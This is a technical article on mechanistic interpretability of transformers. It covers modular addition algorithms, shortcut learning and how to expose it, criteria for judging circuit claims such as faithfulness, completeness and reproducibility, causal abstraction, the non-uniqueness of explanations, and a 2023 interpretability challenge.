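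On a clock face, 2 + 6 and 3 + 5 both make 8, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can identify the sum from the line nearest to the midpoint. This works poorly for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ.

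For one frequency, the two methods give a candidate answer c these scores:

- **Clock:** cos(w(a+b−c))
- **Pizza:** |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite, so the right answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers, unlike in the Clock. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale where values near 0 indicate a Pizza and values near 1 a Clock. Two typical networks had values of 0.17 and 0.85.

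The networks also differ in their gradients. A midpoint depends equally on both numbers, so a small change to either has the same effect on the output. The cosine similarity between the gradients for the two numbers was 0.99 in the Pizza network and 0.33 in the Clock network.

A complete Pizza network handles opposite numbers correctly because it uses several circles with different frequencies, and numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8 percent overall and to zero at particular distances between the numbers. Accuracy was 91.4 percent with three circles and 100 percent with all six. The Clock network needed only three circles for a perfect score.

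The strength of attention helps determine which method a network learns. Zhong and colleagues blended normal attention with a fixed, uniform version. Networks with mostly normal attention learned the Clock, and those with mostly uniform attention learned the Pizza. Wider networks needed a larger share of normal attention to learn the Clock.

Later work disputes how different the two methods are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that both compute the same mapping from two circles to one, through different intermediate representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by combining several partial descriptions of it. Even if these accounts are right at a general level, the distinction is still useful because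 the two kinds of network respond differently when a researcher removes some of their circles.

### Connected points in a graph

In graph connectivity, the choice of training data can determine whether a model learns an algorithm or a shortcut. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points. The models had to predict, for every pair of points, whether a path connects them. Their accuracy was almost perfect on new random graphs but fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, or of two separate groups in which every point is linked to every other point in its group.

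The shortcut is to count links, because two points with many links in a random graph are probably connected. In the two separate groups, every point has many links, but no path leads from one group to the other.

The full algorithm extends each point's reach, the distance within which it has information about all other points, layer by layer. If every point has reach d, attention can match two points when the regions they have information about overlap, which means the points are at most 2d apart. Each then receives the other's information, which extends d further, so its reach grows to 3d. Starting from direct neighbours, the reach is 3 after one layer, 9 after two and 3^L after L layers. Ye and colleagues proved that this limit is exact for a simplified transformer with non-negative weights.

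The longest path in a chain of ten points has 9 links, so a two-layer model should handle it. Ye and colleagues argue that the training data was the problem. Some random graphs contain paths too long for the algorithm to follow in two layers. Link counting still often gives the right answer on those graphs, so training rewards it.

A standard two-layer transformer trained only on graphs whose longest shortest path was at most 9 succeeded on the chains and also improved on the two groups. But removing too many graphs can also hurt generalisation. A simplified one-layer model with a reach of 3 didn't generalise well if its training graphs stopped at 2. The best training set included problems up to the model's limit and almost none beyond it.

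### Finding shortcuts without looking inside

Testing a model's behavior can also reveal a shortcut behind a perfect score, without internal analysis. Ye and colleagues exposed link counting with two simple kinds of graph, and Lin and colleagues found the problem with subtraction by sorting the model's errors. The researchers discussed in the previous section tested one-digit lookahead in addition with chosen problems. Longer sequences also separate the parity-associative models from the associative ones.

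Even in sorting, testing on longer lists would have been enough to separate the two groups of models. Gatmiry and colleagues note that Yan and others found in 2020 that sorting transformers have trouble with numbers close together, so a careful tester could have tried lists of such numbers without examining the model's internals. Removing the second attention layer revealed the difference between the groups at the training length, and later experiments showed why closely spaced numbers matter.

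Some tests rule out a shortcut only by choosing suitable inputs. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues asked models questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might guess the answer because it had seen her name near "United States", so they dropped questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

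*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) rules out guessing by similarity more strictly. In the main test, a small transformer predicts rows of zeros and ones. Each new value is 1 if an odd number of three neighbouring cells are 1, and training hides the result for one of the eight possible patterns. Changing any one cell flips the result, so a model that copies the answer from the most similar patterns will always get the hidden one wrong. The hidden result still affects later rows, which gives the model indirect evidence about it.

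Only 8 of 80 training runs recovered the hidden result in the standard training time, though many more did with longer training. The hidden pattern therefore distinguishes between runs without any internal analysis. Gray then used probes and layer removal to confirm that successful models compute the rule in their second layer.

The Pizza is different because the complete network answers every input correctly, so it isn't a shortcut by the definition used here. A shortcut gives a wrong answer on at least one input. That input is hard to find among an enormous number of others, but knowing the mechanism can narrow the search.

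### How to find inputs that break a shortcut

The multi-step sums provide a convenient example of the procedure:

1. **Write the suspected shortcut as an exact rule.** Here the rule is to add all the numbers with the signs in front of them.
2. **Find inputs where the rule and the full algorithm disagree.** They always agree if no step subtracts a variable. For a=6+2, b=3−a, c=4+b, the shortcut gives 15 and the right answer is 22.
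3. **Calculate how often such inputs occur in the ordinary test.** If their share is p, a test of n random problems misses them all with probability (1 − p)^n. The two-column addition rule from the previous section gets the thousands digit wrong in 0.45 percent of problems, so 100 random problems would miss the error 64 percent of the time.
4. **Pair each input with a matched control.** Replacing b=3−a with b=a−3 keeps the same numbers and the same number of steps, but the shortcut now works. If the model fails on both, the problem may simply be too hard.
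5. **Predict the wrong answer.** If the model uses the shortcut, its wrong answers should cluster at 15. Errors spread over all 23 values would point to a different cause.
6. **Repeat the test on several training runs.** The sorting models differed only in their starting weights, so a result from one run may not hold for the next.

A researcher who doesn't suspect a particular shortcut can start with an internal experiment and break down its results by properties of the input. A component that matters on only some inputs is worth investigating, because the model may be using a different method on the rest. For the sorting models, breaking down the results by gap showed that removing the second attention layer had little effect at a gap of 1 in most two-stage models but a large effect at wider gaps. This suggested testing lists with unusual gaps.

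If the model passes, the researcher has ruled out that shortcut on those inputs, but the model may have another. If it fails in the predicted way, patching can show whether the shortcut is responsible. For the sums, this means changing the earlier numbers while holding the intermediate result fixed. A model that uses the intermediate result should give the same answer, while one that adds the separate numbers may not.

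## Judging a claim about where and how a model computes

Experiments like these usually end in a claim about a circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Often the claim also names an algorithm that the circuit is supposed to carry out. A reader can put such a claim through the following tests in order:

| Test | What counts as passing |
| --- | --- |
| Run the circuit without the rest of the model | The output nearly matches the full model's |
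| Remove the same parts from the circuit and from the full model | The two outputs stay close, whichever parts are missing |
| Look for surplus parts | Every part matters, at least once some others are gone |
| Remove a random set of equal size, then another task's circuit | Removing the claimed circuit does clearly more damage than either |
| Use new inputs | The scores hold on examples that played no part in the search, and on other versions of the task |
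| Repeat the search | Resampled data, other reasonable settings and other training runs give mostly the same parts |
| Swap intermediate values | The answer changes when the algorithm predicts a change, and only then |

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The first three tests come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Let M be the full model, and let F(C) be the average logit difference when a researcher replaces everything outside circuit C with average activations.

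- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** for every set K of parts of C, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small.
- **Minimality:** for every part v of C, there is some set K of other parts (possibly empty) such that removing v after K changes F substantially.

An invented model has four parts that might affect a carry. Head H fetches the units digits and MLP P computes the carry from them, so neither works without the other. MLP S uses a shortcut, favouring a carry whenever the first number's units digit is high. The fourth part, Q, does nothing for this task. On ordinary problems, H and P together give a logit difference of 4, with or without S. If H or P is missing, the difference is 2 with S and 0 without it.

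| Circuit | Gap to the full model | Largest gap after removing the same parts from both | Surplus parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H, P | 0 | 2 | none |
| H, P, S | 0 | 0 | none |
| H, P, S, Q | 0 | 0 | Q |

The circuit of H and P is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Removing P lowers the circuit's score to 0, while the full model without P still scores 2 by using the shortcut. A researcher who published this circuit would have no reason to test the problems on which the shortcut is wrong. Removing S alone from the three-part circuit doesn't change the score, so S seems unnecessary unless P is also removed. The definition of minimality therefore allows other components to be removed before testing whether a given one matters.

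Wang and colleagues applied the tests to their own circuit of 26 attention heads for the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small. The circuit's logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 percent. Every head accounted for at least 1 percent of the full model's difference in some setting. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups with the same role, from both circuit and model left only small gaps between the two. But when they chose the heads one by one to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09.

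They also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, which take over through self-repair, and the heads that lower the right name's score. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the fuller circuit, so faithfulness alone would have favoured it. But removing whole groups of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete.

It also helps to check which parts the researchers never removed. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs in place, and GPT-2 small can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The 87 percent therefore applies to the 26 heads and all the MLPs combined.

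### Random sets and other tasks

Removing any large part of a network does some damage, so measuring that damage needs a baseline. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared published circuits with 100 random ones at each of several sizes. The name circuit and the circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year were both more faithful than even random circuits 90 percent as large as the model.

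Beating a random circuit is an easier test than it seems, because a random circuit fails if it misses one essential connection. Passing the test shows that the published circuit contains the essential connections, but it may also contain unnecessary ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the year circuit, and about 20 percent in the name circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

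Three stricter tests require that the circuit and the model be equally likely to score higher on a random input, that the model without the circuit keep no information about the task, and that the circuit have no surplus connections. Two circuits that engineers had written directly into a transformer's weights passed all three. None of four circuits from trained transformers passed the first test, and the name and year circuits failed all three.

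Comparing a task's circuit with another task's circuit is a stricter test than comparing it with a random set of components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLPs in five models for six tasks, including addition, the name task and school science questions. On five of the tasks, removing the circuit lowered accuracy more than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. But with circuits from EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages along a path, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

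The reason is that the circuits consist largely of the same MLPs. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while circuits found by two attribution methods for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. The claim that the MLP in layer 12 matters for addition can therefore pass the comparison with random components and be just as true of science questions. For a claim about carrying, sums without a carry can serve as the other task, as in Kruthoff's ablations.

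Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied between examples. In the median case, neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4 percent of each example's circuit.

### New inputs and new versions of the task

Researchers should score a circuit on examples they didn't use to find it, since the search may have picked up accidents of the sample. This is not enough if the new examples come from the same mixture as the old ones. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by deliberately mixing addition with questions about which object is in which box. They kept the top 5 percent of connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured faithfulness on the scale used in MIB, where 1 matches the full model:

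| Examples used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. In the circuit from the mixture, 15 percent of the connections came only from the addition circuit, 55 percent came only from the box circuit, and 28 percent were in both, although the circuit looks like one mechanism that does both tasks.

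The same problem can occur within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote several versions of each of four tasks, changing the wording, the subject or the complexity, and found a circuit for each version. They tested 136 pairs of versions. Each circuit worked on the other version in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the prompt scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

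About three quarters of these pairs come from the box task, so the proportions may not hold for other tasks. Of the five addition pairs, three transferred both ways and two only one way. Even when transfer works only one way, the two versions' mechanisms may be related, because one may include the other.

Rai and colleagues' remedy is to group the examples by which connections receive high attribution scores, then search for a circuit within each group. In three mixtures of different tasks, every group contained examples of only one task. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the groups also largely separated the two versions, though the researchers had supplied the number of versions. Only four of those seven pairs produced circuits that clearly covered different versions. On the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than splitting the examples at random. Its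 groups are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test.

Inputs designed from the claimed mechanism are a harder test of it than more inputs like the original ones. The name circuit works by detecting which name appears twice, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the other name too. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the extra sentence repeated the name that already appeared twice. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these inputs without knowing about the circuit.

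### Repeating the search

A circuit also depends on the particular examples and settings used to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much, using EAP-IG and related methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each task they drew 100 new datasets from the original one, with repeats allowed (bootstrap resampling), and ran the whole circuit search on each. The average overlap between two of the resulting circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of 25 connections each have about this overlap if they share 18 of the 32 connections that appear in either one.

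Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, although both disagreed with the full model on about 20 percent of inputs. On the name task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared connection out of 14.

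The name result is less damaging than it looks because all of those circuits would have failed the first test. Each had 12 connections or fewer, and its output differed from the model's on at least 69 percent of inputs. The year result is harder to dismiss.

Some of the variation in a connection's measured effect comes from real differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues patched every connection exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its average. With the basic gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Exact patching would remove the estimation error but not the differences between prompts.

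One suggested minimum, still tentative, is an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Overlap counts all connections equally, so a circuit could fail because its minor connections vary, even if its most important ones stay the same. For a claim about one MLP, a more direct check is to report how many of the 100 searches rank that MLP first.

A claim about transformers in general also needs evidence from several training runs, as the sorting models showed, because resampling the data doesn't show what another run would produce. Several runs aren't necessary for a claim about one released model.

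### Matching a model to an algorithm

Once the tests above have identified which parts matter, causal abstraction tests whether those parts carry out the proposed algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, assigns each variable to a place in the model, and makes the same swap in both, replacing a variable's value with its value from another input. In the model, the swap is an activation patch, and the algorithm supplies the expected answer. For example, adding 52 and 17 with the carry from 28 + 35 gives 79 instead of 69, so the matching patch should make the model answer 79. In the definition Mueller and colleagues use, the algorithm is an abstraction of the model, under a given assignment, when every such swap gives the same output in both. Since real models rarely achieve this, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, which *Combining Causal Models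 for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the proportion of swaps on which the two outputs agree.

The share of swaps that match the algorithm's prediction should be compared with a baseline. With random digits, the units column produces a carry 45 percent of the time, so two random problems have the same carry in 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5 percent of cases. For those pairs, the algorithm predicts that the swap won't change the answer. Swapping activations that play no part in addition would therefore score about 50 percent if the model always adds correctly. Researchers should report results separately for swaps that should change the answer and swaps that should not.

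The map from a network's states to an algorithm's states can also do some of the computation credited to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives a formal definition in which every state of the algorithm must correspond to some state of the network, and interventions on the two must match. The definition doesn't limit how complicated the map may be. A complicated enough map could work out the carry from two stored digits, just as an overly powerful probe can. Researchers should therefore state whether they allowed the map to use only single neurons, linear directions or something more flexible.

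In a related method, causal scrubbing, the researcher replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this makes no difference. If the model's behaviour changes, the hypothesis is incomplete. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) attributes the method to Chan and colleagues (2022).

### Many explanations for one small network

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit.

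One study found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit had 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that fitted their activations, for a total of 45,543. For example, XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and the same activations may fit either.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from only two candidate algorithms. They found 159 ways to assign the algorithms' variables to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. These included assignments for both algorithms, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

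In a larger set of networks trained on simple logic functions, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

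The circuit counts overstate the problem for someone who applies all the tests. A circuit counted if it gave the right outputs, even if it had surplus connections, and two circuits that differed by one connection counted separately. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has few outputs to match. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, up to about four. But the 159 assignments had passed the interchange test, so stricter tests on circuits wouldn't rule them out.

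Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, report a similar result for GPT-2, a pretrained language model. They searched for a circuit for the name task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With everything else set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time.

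Chen and colleagues' figures cast some doubt on their conclusion that several mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation. Removing the first circuit leaves 93 percent of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to 46 percent, about chance. Either the shared connections are essential or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive. A search that can choose freely among some 32,000 connections may assemble a circuit that the model doesn't normally use. The result is still a good reason not to call a circuit *the* mechanism just because it works in isolation.

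As Méloux and colleagues point out, someone who wants only to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. But uniqueness matters a great deal for a localisation claim, because "this MLP computes the carry" is false if the model computes the carry elsewhere.

### Looking for what stays the same

One reply is to look for what all successful models have in common instead of asking which circuit is the true one. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) searches a layer's activations for small sets of directions that have high variance and strongly affect the output. A set is a core if keeping only those directions preserves the model's performance and removing them reduces it to near chance.

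Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers on sequences of four symbols, in which each symbol's probabilities depended only on the previous symbol. Each model had a core of three directions out of 64. The cores were nearly at right angles to one another, but a linear map could translate one almost perfectly into another. Schiffman also fitted a linear rule for how the core's state changes from one symbol to the next. The rule's eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a linear system evolves) closely matched those of the process that generated the data.

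The agreement is less surprising than it seems, because a model that predicts these sequences well needs to distinguish only four situations, one for each current symbol. Four points normally span three dimensions, and a linear map can turn any such set of four into any other. The eigenvalues would also match if the core only recorded the current symbol, because the symbols follow the process. The removal tests show that the models use these directions, but the fitted rule doesn't show that the models compute the process there.

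Addition modulo 53 is a better test. In three two-layer transformers, cores formed at about the time the models began to solve new problems, and the fitted rule for adding 1 was a set of rotations, as in the angle method. But the frequencies differed between runs, and the core grew from about 15 to 50 directions when training continued with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Only the use of rotations stayed the same, and this probably wouldn't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, since both place numbers on circles.

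Schiffman found a single direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural in six pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-32B. Reversing it made GPT-2 Medium write "all men is created equal". Positions along this direction also correlated across model families, at 0.62 to 0.94. This is good causal evidence for a shared variable, though singular versus plural is about the simplest variable a model could have.

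In the more demanding name task, a core at the last token was enough to preserve the answer, but removing it left the behaviour largely intact, so it would have failed the completeness test. Performance fell close to chance only when Schiffman also removed a second core, at the repeated name. A linear rule linking the two cores predicted how the second changed after a swap in the first. The target model's own rule predicted 77 percent of that change, and a rule translated from another model into the target's activations predicted 60 percent. This is the strongest evidence here that different models share a step of a computation.

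Cores solve only part of the identifiability problem. Recurrence across models helps rule out explanations that are accidents of one training run. But two different algorithms can share the same recurring features, and a core doesn't show which head or MLP produced its contents. A useful test would be to extract cores from the XOR networks, where researchers can list the competing explanations.

### A network with a planted function

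For a public challenge in 2023, the organiser trained a one-layer transformer on a secret function and asked contestants to recover the function and the network's mechanism. The input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the output was 0 or 1. The network's output matched the function's on 98.6 percent of all 12,769 pairs.

The first team to respond argued that the network hadn't learned the function. The labels form areas with straight and curved borders when plotted on a grid, and the team claimed that the network had memorised a compressed version of this plot. In their account, each number adds a stored amount to each of two totals, and the network answers 1 when both totals pass a threshold. They tested this with causal scrubbing, replacing everything that was irrelevant under their account, and the network still gave its original answer on about 94 percent of pairs. The organiser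 accepted the solution, with the reservation that the team hadn't recovered the function.

Another researcher later disagreed that the network had only memorised. In this account, each row of the grid follows one of six patterns, such as all 1s or 0s followed by 1s, and groups of neurons fill in the left or right part of a row. Four selected neurons out of 1,024 were enough to match the network's answer on 98.7 percent of pairs. The researcher also built weights by hand that reproduced the function perfectly using this method, which shows that a transformer could work this way, but not that this one did. The points where a row changes from 0 to 1 may still be partly memorised, so both accounts could be partly right.

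The two analyses did differ on attention. When the first team fixed every head's attention at its average, the network kept 92.9 percent of its answers, and the team expected the remaining changes to be noise. The later researcher let one of the eight heads vary, and agreement rose to 97.1 percent. That head evidently does something systematic that the first account left out.

The secret function matches the network's answers on 98.6 percent of pairs, more often than the first team's account did under scrubbing. If we judged explanations only by how well they match the network's outputs, the secret function would be the better one, even if the network contains nothing like it.
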